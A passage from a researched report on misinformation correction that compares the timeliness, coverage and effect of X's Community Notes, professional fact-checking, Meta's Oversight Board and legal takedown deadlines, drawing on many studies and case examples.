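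Most of these measures can only hold a note back, which protects readers from bad notes but can't rescue a good one that is under attack. The search for suspicious accounts might rescue one, since X can discard a coordinated group's ratings and score the note again. But thousands of real people responding to a single appeal on Telegram are probably harder to detect than fake accounts that always vote together. X also locks each note's status after two weeks, which limits how long a campaign can go on, though few people are likely to see the post by then.

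Selvam and colleagues point out that X could make manipulation harder by raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, but this would also delay good notes. They prefer the check with requested ratings partly because it doesn't slow down the evaluation of notes.

### Is agreement the right test?

The best evidence for the agreement rule comes from surveys that Twitter ran before it adopted the algorithm. Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

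The 41% figure is probably somewhat too high. The survey covered only 38 notes, and Twitter used it to choose among several algorithms, so luck may have contributed to the best result. A second survey in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, although it included some notes that scored slightly too low for display. In that survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The rule selected notes that people on both sides found more helpful than those chosen by a large majority, but the political divide remained.

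Supporters also argue that people trust Community Notes because of who judges the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by members of X's team, makes this case, arguing that it matters little who drafts a note as long as a diverse group of people decides whether to show it. X says its staff can't edit notes. It also publishes the code and the ratings, which is how DiResta could investigate the Los Angeles failure.

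A weaker rule could have made things worse in that case. Eight of the 60 proposed notes argued that the false claim was true. If X had relied on a simple majority, and most raters had come from the audience spreading the claim, it might have shown one of those eight under a post with millions of views. The agreement rule kept out the false notes, but it also kept out the accurate ones, so the false post stayed up without any correction.

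The deeper criticism is that the algorithm measures whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. The two usually coincide, but Li and colleagues accept that a persuasive, inaccurate note could win support from both sides. When the sides dispute a plain fact, no threshold solves the problem, because one low enough to pass an accurate note that only one side accepts would also pass misleading notes with one-sided support.

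A platform could instead let someone else decide such cases. DiResta supports Community Notes but wants them to complement professional fact-checking, not replace it. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), DiResta grants that requiring agreement makes notes seem more legitimate, even though well-supported corrections on highly partisan subjects often don't appear. In 2020, platforms would probably have checked the Pratt claim against the official count and labelled the posts without waiting for both sides to agree. But such labels met with the distrust of fact-checkers described earlier, which Community Notes was designed to overcome.

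## How late notes arrive and how much spread they prevent

Even a note that raters on both sides accept usually appears after most of the sharing is over. About half of the notes X shows appear more than 15 hours after the post. Researchers estimate that showing a note prevents between 12% and 21% of a post's reposts on average. Most posts that contributors try to correct never have a note shown.

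### Fifteen hours or fourteen days

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of these delays, covering about 1.8 million notes. The median time from a post to its first shown note was 15.3 hours for notes from January 2023 to May 2025. De la Fuente and colleagues found nearly the same median, 15.6 hours, for English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, however, reports that notes took an average of 14 days to go live in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

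The difference arises partly because DDIA reports a mean, which a few very late notes can pull far above the median, or middle value. For example, if five notes appear after 6, 10, 15, 24 and 270 hours, their median delay is 15 hours and their mean delay is 65 hours. The real data look similar, with a mean delay of 65.7 hours in Razuvayevskaya's study.

That still leaves a large gap, and the starting points make it harder to explain. DDIA counts from when the note was submitted, not from when the post went up, which should make its figure shorter. Yet its average is about fifteen times the mean of 21.7 hours that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues got when they counted from the same point.

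The two teams probably measured to different end points. Razuvayevskaya's team measured the time until a note first reached its final status. DDIA measured the time until a note was published "in a definite way", a phrase it doesn't define further. The public data also include the time at which X locks a note's status, two weeks after someone writes it, so measuring up to the lock would give an average of 14 days.

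The same explanation fits the figure for 2022. X introduced the lock in January 2023 and applied it to older notes too, so a note from September 2022 would have got its lock after about four months. If this is right, the fall from 100 days to 14 reflects a new rule at X, and readers saw the notes much sooner than 100 or even 14 days.

| Study | Clock runs from | Notes or posts from | Median | Mean |
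|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | Post to shown note | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | 14.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post to shown note | Oct 2022 – June 2024 | 18.1 hours | 61.4 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post to shown note | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Post to shown note | Mar 2024 – Mar 2025 | 15.6 hours | – |
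| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Draft to shown note | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| DDIA | Draft to "definite" publication | Early 2025 | – | 14 days |

The mean in the first row is unusually close to the median. The researchers tracked retweets for only 36 hours after each tweet, so they may have left out notes that came later.

Subtracting the two medians from Razuvayevskaya's study suggests that about nine hours pass before someone writes the successful note and another six before raters approve it. These figures are approximate because medians don't add up exactly, but the split resembles the one for health notes described earlier. Even if raters agreed instantly, a typical note would still be about nine hours late. Some of that wait may occur because the most active 1% of authors wrote 28% of all notes and the top 10% wrote 58%, so a false post may go without a note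 until one of them sees it.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the later a note was written, the longer raters took to approve it and the less likely they were to do so. Raters may have moved on to newer posts by then. But obvious fakes could also attract quick notes and quick agreement. If so, writing notes on less obvious fakes sooner would help less than the correlation suggests.

### What a shown note does to sharing

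Reposts decline as a post ages, with or without a note. Suppose a post gets 100 reposts an hour before its note appears and 20 an hour afterwards. If similar posts without a note fall from 100 to 50 over the same period, the note accounts only for the drop from 50 to 20, a reduction of 60%. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences, and its results depend on how similar the comparison posts are.

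*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of this kind. It is the published version of the 2024 preprint discussed earlier, with the number of posts revised from 237,677 to 237,180 and the reduction in spread from 62.0% to 61.2%. The team recorded each post's reposts for 36 hours and paired posts that showed a note with posts that didn't but were similar in topic, tone and the author's following. Notes cut reposts by 36% in the first hour and by 67% in the twelfth. The effect was smaller for political posts and for accounts with many followers.

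Matching can't rule out every difference. Raters may agree most easily on claims that are already being discredited, which people might have stopped sharing anyway. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, Thomas Renault and two co-authors avoided much of this problem by comparing tweets whose notes scored just above or just below X's threshold for display. The notes on 575 tweets had scored just high enough to be shown (0.40 to 0.43), and those on 711 had just missed (0.37 to 0.40). Notes that close in score should be about equally good, so whether X showed them was largely luck. Showing the note reduced retweets by 49%. A second comparison, of 1,700 pairs of tweets that had spread almost equally far before the note appeared, gave a reduction of 52%.

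The threshold method measures only the effect of notes that barely passed. Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher scores reduced sharing more, so 49% may understate the effect of the average note.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) used another method in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, published in PNAS. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, checking engagement every five minutes. For each of the 6,757 posts that received a shown note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts without a shown note whose reposts, likes, replies and views had followed the same course until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes got 46% fewer reposts than their synthetic controls.

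So three quite different methods suggest that a note cuts later reposts by roughly half or a little more. Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the preprint, Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by only about 25% in the programme's first two months but by 70% after 21 months, and Slaughter's data come from fairly early in that period.

Views fell much less than reposts. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that a note reduced later likes by 44%, later replies by 22% and later views by only 13.5%. Many people presumably see a post because they follow its author or because X recommends it, and fewer reposts don't change that. The worked example at the start assumed that a note halves all later views, so it overstated the effect. With a reduction of 13.5%, a note that appears after 15 hours prevents about 2% of a post's views instead of 9%.

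Late notes can still be useful to the remaining viewers, who see the correction together with the claim. How much it changes their beliefs is discussed later. According to Renault and colleagues, X's algorithm did not make posts less visible for having a note, so the drop in reposts seems to have come from users who read the note and decided not to share the post.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. In Renault's data, 15.8% of tweets whose notes scored just above the threshold had disappeared, compared with 8.6% of those just below it. The researchers could not get retweet figures for deleted tweets, so their estimates leave out this benefit.

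### How much of the spread comes first

All three teams also estimated how much notes reduce a post's total reposts, including those made before the note appeared. These reductions are much smaller. Renault's team put the figure at 16% to 21%, Slaughter's at 11.6% and Chuai's at 14.9%.

The formula from the start of this account shows how late these notes were. The share of spread still to come when a note appeared is the share of total spread it prevented, divided by the fraction by which it reduced later sharing. If notes halve later sharing and prevent 16% to 21% of the total, then 32% to 42% of the spread was still to come when they appeared, and 58% to 68% had already happened.

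| Study | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts overall | Spread before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 49–52% | 16–21% | 58–68% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46% | 12% | 75% |
| Chuai and colleagues | 61% | 15% | 76% |

These notes prevented slightly more retweets than their typical delay would suggest. By 15 hours a tweet has usually had almost 80% of its retweets, so halving the rest would prevent only about 10% of the total. Renault's team explain that notes appear sooner on highly visible tweets. Chuai's figures are consistent with this. The average post lost 14.9% of its reposts, but the average number of reposts fell 19%, from a predicted 2,222 to 1,792, so the most popular posts must have lost a larger share than the others.

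A late note also has less effect on the sharing that remains. In the preprint, Chuai and colleagues found that notes shown 4 to 8 hours after the post cut later reposts by 68%, while those shown after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46%. Under the six-hour halving rule, a note at 6 hours would prevent 34% of all reposts, and a note at 22 hours would prevent less than 4%.

To isolate the effect of speed, Chuai and colleagues simulated the same notes appearing at a fixed time after each post. If all the notes had appeared after two hours, total reposts would have fallen by 52%. Notes that appeared after more than 24 hours had no statistically significant effect on the total.

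The two-hour figure is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that contributors could write the same notes that early, with the same evidence. In Southport, police took about nineteen hours to confirm that the suspect's name was wrong, so a contributor writing a note after two hours could have said only that nobody had verified it.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that engagement with misleading tweets fell after notes became visible to all US users on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. They examined tweets from July 2021 to April 2023.

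This study tested the whole programme, so it included every tweet on which contributors had written a note, and most of those tweets never had a note displayed. The few notes that did appear came late, and notes reduced sharing less in those first months than they did later. As a rough illustration, suppose that X showed a note on one tweet in ten, that a quarter of the spread was still to come, and that the note cut that remaining spread by 25%. Total retweets would fall by about 0.6%, far too little to stand out from the normal variation in Twitter traffic.

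The team also compared tweets that had a shown note with tweets that did not. Renault and colleagues object that this comparison used each tweet's final totals, so it could not separate sharing before the note from sharing after it. Popular tweets are also more likely to get a note, so comparing totals can hide a note's effect. In the later preprint, posts with a shown note had a median of 432 reposts, compared with 258 for other posts, even though the notes had reduced reposts in the first group.

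The two sets of findings are compatible. Chuai and Tian's team suspected that notes came too late to affect a post's most viral stage. The later studies confirmed this and also showed that a note reduces the sharing that follows it.

### Notes that never appear

The reductions of 12% to 21% apply only to posts on which X displayed a note. In Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data, raters reached a verdict on just 11.5% of notes, counting the notes they agreed to reject. X displayed a note on about 134,000, or 10.5%, of the roughly 1.28 million posts for which someone had proposed one.

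If all these posts had spread equally far, and the notes that appeared prevented 14.9% of reposts of the posts they were attached to, the programme would have prevented about 1.6% of all reposts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because posts with shown notes tend to be more popular. The other posts shouldn't all be counted as failures, because contributors also propose notes on many opinions and jokes, and some notes merely argue that the post needs no correction.

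Accurate notes can also go unpublished. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that tracks online speech, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections. X did not display accurate corrections on 209 of them, or 74%, according to Fortune (2024). De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed 25 of the most heavily rated proposed notes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of the 11. As in the Los Angeles case, these notes had plenty of ratings.

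Other notes fail because nobody rates them. DDIA found that 8% of English-language notes from 2024 had never received a rating, and that the share had risen to 17% by early 2025. Over a similar period, the share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9%. DDIA downloaded its data in mid-March 2025, when the newest notes were only days old, which exaggerates both changes somewhat. But *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had also been broadly falling since May 2024. The published share of Spanish-language notes rose instead, from 3.6% to 7.1%.

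Some readers also miss a note because it has already disappeared. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X later stopped showing 13,202 of the 43,782 notes it had displayed, or 30%. Delay statistics normally measure when a note appears, so a note that disappears within a day can look as successful as one that stays.

### Two crises and an election

Notes do worst when many false claims appear at once and reliable facts are scarce. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the United States in autumn 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about the storms. Together the posts had more than 111 million views. Only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours to appear, about three times the usual delay. Under the halving rule, less than 1% of a post's spread remains by then.

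The 46-hour figure may be unreliable because it is based on only five posts, ten per cent of the sample, and the researchers call it an average in one place and a median in another. The low coverage is more informative. Of the 45 posts without a visible note, half had at least one proposed note that never got enough support. The other half, more than twenty posts, had no proposed note, although they were some of the most popular falsehoods about the storms.

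In another sample of 50 popular posts, all with false claims about the identity of the gunman who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% received a note. Of the remaining posts, only about 15% had a proposed one. Nobody had drafted a note for most of the posts, so faster writing could have helped far more than in the hurricane sample. Both samples included only popular posts, so the results may not hold for false claims in general.

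Notes were even rarer in the NewsGuard study of the US midterms mentioned earlier, where 93.1% of items had none. Some news reports describe these items as posts and others as claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), the figure refers to a sample of posts spreading 27 false claims. The posts spreading 23 of those claims went unflagged, a failure rate of 85% when counted by claim.

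The coverage doesn't give the sample size, but The Straits Times reports that 13 posts had notes. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard examined 188 or 189 posts.

NewsGuard's method for choosing them is less clear. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP's report on the study gave no dates or method. NewsGuard also runs an election tracker, which at the time listed 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms, with 55% of the appearances (about 210) on X. That is close enough to 188 to suggest that the sample came from the tracker, though neither report confirms it. In any case, NewsGuard started from claims it had already identified as false and widespread, so the sample doesn't represent all election posts on X.

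The study also took its count before the vote on 3 November, so some of the posts without notes may have received one later. For readers who wanted accurate information before they voted, a late note was hardly better than none. The posts without notes had already drawn millions of interactions, and they included at least four false claims that Elon Musk had promoted to his 241.5 million followers.

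### The gap in 2026

There is little evidence that notes now reach readers much sooner. The median delay was between 14 and 18 hours in every study of posts from late 2022 to spring 2025. The faster scoring system that X introduced in October 2024 had no obvious effect on these figures, although the data that extend past that date also cover many months before it.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) has the most recent timing data. It covers 29,294 posts that users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to fact-check in January and February 2026. Among posts with at least one note, contributors wrote the first one a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok. The first shown note came a median of 7.3 hours after that question.

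This may not be an improvement on 15 hours, because it is measured from when someone asks Grok about a post, which may be many hours after the post goes up. Wack and Warren also used a 10% sample of questions, so someone had often asked earlier than their data show. The total delay after posting could be anywhere from slightly over seven hours to 15 hours.

Coverage was low here too. By October, 84.4% of the posts had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one on display. Many didn't need one, since Grok judged about half of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict. But contributors had written notes on 4,565 posts, and X was displaying one on only 968 of them, or 21%.

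The number of notes has grown much faster than the number of ratings. The public data held about 1.8 million notes in July 2025 and 3.1 million in October 2026. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. AI note writers probably account for part of the growth in notes.

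## Professional fact-checkers, review boards and legal deadlines

Professional fact-checkers can publish a finding without waiting for political opponents to agree on it, so that wait doesn't delay the correction of a checkable claim like the one about Spencer Pratt's votes. They are limited mainly by staff time. Review boards take longer still and decide very few cases. Some governments now set legal deadlines that give platforms days or hours to act.

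### How a fact-check proceeds

Fact-checkers first have to choose which claims to check. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es gets hundreds of queries a day from readers and learns of most hoaxes this way. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, software also flags possible misinformation and puts it in a queue for Meta's partner fact-checkers. The partners prioritise claims that are "timely, trending and consequential", according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

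The fact-checker then traces the claim to its origin, usually asks whoever made it for evidence, and compares it with records, original footage or expert opinion. An editor normally reviews the article before publication. A Meta partner can also rate the post, for example as "false" or "altered". Meta then adds a label and may show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an ad. Users can appeal the rating.

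PolitiFact published its article on the Pratt claim at least four days after the false posts began to spread. That period included a weekend, and the dates don't show how much of it went into research. By then, most posts have done nearly all their spreading, so an article like this mainly helps when somebody repeats the claim.

Even urgent reports sent through priority channels can take more than five days to resolve. Meta accepts such reports from "Trusted Partners", a network of charities, humanitarian agencies and researchers in 113 countries. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta resolved 81% of these cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, even though it received four times as much material.

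Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. In an earlier opinion on Covid-19 misinformation, the Board found that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of items in Meta's queues. Community Notes also leaves most posts uncorrected. Volunteers propose notes on many of them, but raters then disagree or don't rate the notes.

### Notes that cite fact-checkers

Community Notes depends partly on the professionals' work. For Maldita.es' *Faster, trusted, and more useful*, the organisation examined 1,175,837 notes from 2024 and found that 3.7% linked to a recognised fact-checking organisation. Only X itself and Wikipedia were more common sources. Notes with such links did better at every stage:

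| | All notes | Notes citing fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown | 8.3% | 12% |
| Median time from post to draft (shown notes) | 4 h 48 min | 4 h 25 min |
| Median time from draft to display (shown notes) | 6 h 4 min | 5 h 40 min |

The median time from post to note was 90 minutes shorter for notes citing fact-checkers. This is more than the sum of the two savings in the table because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians of its parts. Under the six-hour halving rule used earlier, a note that appears 90 minutes sooner leaves about 19% more views still to come.

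Maldita.es has an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison doesn't prove that the links persuaded raters. Fact-checkers choose claims that evidence can settle, and raters might agree on notes about those claims anyway. A better test would compare notes on the same post with and without a link.

The timing suggests that contributors rely on existing research. Half of the shown notes citing fact-checkers were submitted as drafts within four and a half hours of the post. A fact-checking desk can rarely research and publish an article that quickly, so many of these notes probably cite an article about an earlier appearance of the same claim. Without that article, the contributor would have to do the research or, more likely, would leave the post alone.

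The 3.7% figure may understate this dependence. Another study, cited in the Board's opinion, found that notes used fact-checking sources up to five times more often than earlier research had reported. However, X didn't show 88% of the notes that linked to these sources.

### Software that finds and matches claims

AI already helps professional fact-checkers notice false posts and recognise claims they have checked before. Matching software typically turns a picture or video frame into a short numerical fingerprint and looks for similar fingerprints in other posts. Language models can similarly match differently worded versions of a claim.

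Meta uses matching to copy a fact-checker's rating to identical and nearly identical posts. De la Fuente and colleagues describe a similar system on X, where a note can appear automatically on other posts with the same image, video or link. In the earlier example of one claim in 50 versions, perfect matching would replace 50 checks with one, but software that recognised only exact copies might not save any checks.

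Meta's software flagged the AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in Haifa, described at the start, for fact-checkers on 15 June 2025, the day it was posted. But no fact-checker reviewed it. The Oversight Board said this was not unusual, because Meta flags more material than its fact-checking partners can handle. Meta's systems also never passed the nine user reports about the post to a human reviewer.

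The Facebook video may not have needed a new fact-check, because the stills in the Agence France-Presse (AFP) article on the TikTok version matched frames from it. The Board suspects that AFP's rating didn't carry over because Meta's matching was too narrow.

Looser matching would catch more variants, but it could also put a "false" label on a news report that shows the fake to debunk it. A person could review the doubtful matches, and this would still save most of the work because deciding whether two videos are the same takes far less time than checking whether either is genuine. Researching a new claim remains slow unless people trust a chatbot to do it, an option discussed later.

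### After Meta dropped fact-checkers in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. Meta built it on X's public algorithm, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, as on X. Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note doesn't reduce a post's distribution. But contributors can write notes on opinions and on politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking.

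In September 2025 Meta reported that Community Notes had more than 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, and that it had published about 6% of the notes, or some 900. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US had seen a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, takes the 50,000 to be published notes, or one for every 28 contributors, and warns that contributors may lose interest if their notes never appear. The low ratio would not matter much if most people joined only to rate notes.

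A more useful test is whether notes reach the posts that fact-checkers would have labelled. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an analysis for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Corrective notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

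Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labelled through the US fact-checking programme, and that its notes programme is much younger than X's. Both sides can be right, since contributors may label more posts overall while missing nearly all the ones AFP considers important. Under the fact-checking programme, a partner that debunked a post could rate it directly, and the label followed without a vote.

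It is also hard to tell what Meta's doubling means for readers. A note on a harmless joke counts as much as one on a dangerous health claim, and each fact-check also reduced the distribution of the post it covered. A proper comparison of the programmes would require knowing how many views of false claims each programme prevented.

*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 volunteer-written notes that Meta published between 4 October and 3 November 2026, around the US midterm elections. An AI model sorted the notes by topic and classed 1,669, about a quarter, as being about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those, so the exact count is uncertain, but the model saved him from sorting the other 6,200 or so notes himself.

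Some of the political notes debunked claims by politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to do. Many others added unnecessary context or expressed opinions. Raters who usually disagree had still found these notes helpful, which fits the earlier criticism that the algorithm measures helpfulness rather than accuracy.

Meta has not made public how long its notes take to appear. It gave the Oversight Board an average time to agreement, but only in confidence, and said it planned to release data comparable to X's. By the midterms it had published only a page of about 40 recent notes, and Mantzarlis got his larger collection from a data feed behind that page. A Meta spokesperson said that an average of 240 notes were published a day, which is close to Mantzarlis's count.

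### How the Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board's members are outside experts who rule on individual posts and advise Meta on policy. Meta has committed funding for the Board through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases.

The bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025) lay out the steps for a standard case:

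1. A committee of Board members chooses cases by majority vote, using criteria such as importance and value as a precedent. It has up to 90 days from the appeal or referral.
2. Five members form a panel, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. They can request information from Meta and outside experts.
3. The panel deliberates in private. Every member has to vote, and the panel then drafts a decision with its reasons and any dissent.
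4. The whole Board reviews the draft. A majority can send the case to a new panel.

The Board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing that it has chosen a case. A standard case can therefore take six months without missing a deadline, in addition to the time spent on Meta's own appeals. Urgent cases have an expedited procedure with a 30-day limit. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* reports that an expedited decision could come as soon as 48 hours after the Board accepts the case. To save time, the Board skips public comments and a vote of the full membership in these cases.

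The Board decides very few cases by either route. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Two were expedited, 32 were standard, and 31 were summary decisions, which are short rulings on cases where Meta had already admitted a mistake and reversed its decision.

Bodies with simpler tasks handle far more cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between platforms and people in the EU, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. This suggests that many of the appeals the Oversight Board never hears also have merit, though platforms' overall error rate is surely much lower than 59%, since people tend to dispute the decisions they think are wrong.

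### Nine months for one video

The Haifa video went through the standard procedure. Meta gives the date the Board selected the case, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the ruling on 10 March 2026.

| Date | Event | Days since the post |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2025 | A Facebook page posts the video, and software flags it for fact-checkers | 0 |
| 24 June 2025 | Israel and Iran agree to a ceasefire | 9 |
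| 18 November 2025 | The Board announces that it will hear the case | 156 |
| 10 March 2026 | The Board rules against Meta | 268 |

The Board took 112 days from selection to ruling, 22 more than its target. Even an on-time ruling would have come far too late for people who watched the video during the war. More than half of the delay came before the Board announced the case.

Meta's policy staff first looked at the video after the Board had selected it, and decided that too much time had passed for a warning label to be useful. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which marks AI-made material that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Before the ruling, the Board's questions had led Meta to investigate the page, which had 161,000 followers, and to disable three accounts behind it for violations such as misrepresenting who ran them. This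 also removed the page and the video, so there was no longer a post to label.

The recommendations may be the most useful result for later posts. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. Similar cases have followed. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner and made nine more recommendations, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026).

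### The case for a slow board

Meta's Oversight Board decides 65 cases a year, too few to correct individual posts at scale, but one ruling can change how Meta treats millions of later posts. After ruling on an altered video of Joe Biden, the Board recommended that Meta label AI-made material, and Meta began doing so in May 2024. In 29 days that October, people viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram.

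Another recommendation led Meta to let people avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short lesson about the rule. Over three months in early 2025, nearly 3 million Facebook and Instagram users started the lesson, and more than 80% finished it. Changes like these seem worth several months of deliberation, because a badly written rule would cause the same mistake across millions of posts.

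The figures for reach don't show how much harm the changes prevented. People clicked for more information on fewer than 2% of the labelled items on Facebook and about 4% on Instagram, though a label can inform someone who never clicks. Meta might also have introduced AI labels without the Board. The labels left a large gap for videos, because Meta could detect AI automatically only in still images and relied on users to declare it in videos. The Haifa video therefore went unlabelled thirteen months after the policy began.

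Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post, but it doesn't have to follow the Board's wider recommendations. It only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board counts 74% of its 317 recommendations since 2021 as implemented, in progress or describing something Meta says it already does. Published evidence confirms that Meta has fully or partly implemented 107 of them, about a third.

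### What the Board concluded about Community Notes

In November 2025 Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board answered four months later, on 26 March 2026. It supported the idea of adding context without removing speech, but had "serious doubts" that notes could deal with misinformation linked to harm. Its main reasons were that notes appear late, that Meta publishes few of them, and that contributors need reliable sources to cite.

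The Board didn't evaluate the US programme and relied mostly on studies of X. One study, of the Southport riots, found that five high-profile accounts that pushed false information collected more than 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts they published at the height of the riots received a note. Not all of those posts were necessarily false, but one note is very few for accounts with that record.

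The Board therefore advised against introducing notes in countries in a crisis or a long conflict. Meta had told the Board that it had no provisions for adapting or suspending the programme during a crisis. The Board also wanted Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, at least until data showed that Meta's defences worked. It wanted repressive countries left out until Meta could prove that contributors would stay anonymous.

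In its opinion, the Board made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep its professional fact-checkers, but it warned that notes rely on their work. If Meta stops funding fact-checkers and they publish less, contributors will have fewer articles to cite, and the notes may become slower and weaker. Meta's contracts with fact-checkers outside the US continued into 2026, but the Board cited media reports that funding had fallen.

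In June 2026 Meta updated its page *Community Notes PAO* (2025) to say that it would follow the Oversight Board's main recommendation "in part". In September it began testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that the company suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. The Board responded by asking Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

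### Deadlines in law

Legislators can require platforms to act faster. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without the subject's consent, including an AI-made one. They must also remove known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the Act since 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

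India's limits are much shorter and cover more kinds of content. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after a notification from the government or a court, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*. The limit for intimate images shared without consent is now two hours.

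These laws shorten only the last part of the delay. The deadline runs from when the platform receives a request or order, so it doesn't cover the days a victim may take to discover an image. Once the platform has been notified, it can no longer leave a report in a queue for months, as Meta did with the Haifa video.

### From human judgment to automatic removal

A short deadline makes human review expensive because platforms have to staff for sudden peaks. If 1,200 requests arrive at once and each takes a reviewer ten minutes, they require 200 hours of work.

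| Deadline | Reviewers needed at work the whole time |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 5 |
| 36 hours | 6 |
| 3 hours | 67 |
| 2 hours | 100 |

Few platforms will keep 67 trained people on standby for every language they serve. The cheaper options are to automate the decisions or to grant every removal request.

Penalties also encourage platforms to remove images without review. A platform that has run out of time to review a request under the US law risks a penalty of $53,088 if it leaves an unlawful image up. If it removes a lawful one, it might lose $50 (an invented figure) in complaints and advertising. On those numbers, removing every image without review is cheaper than leaving them all up if more than about one request in a thousand is genuine.

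Weak enforcement would reduce the incentive to remove content automatically. If the FTC penalised only one violation in a hundred, automatic removal would be worthwhile only if more than about one request in twelve was genuine. CyberScoop reports that experts have questioned the agency's resources and priorities, so the real incentive may be well below the maximum.

This argument is about incentives, and a count of wrongful removals before and after a deadline took effect would be stronger evidence. But the Indian rules directly encourage automation. Along with the three-hour limit, they expand platforms' duties to detect content proactively, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, and no sizable platform could do that by hand.

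Automatic removal is easier to defend for intimate images than for some other material, because the main question is whether the person shown agreed to publication, and that person usually knows. Once a reviewer has confirmed a request, software can remove identical copies without anyone having to judge each one.

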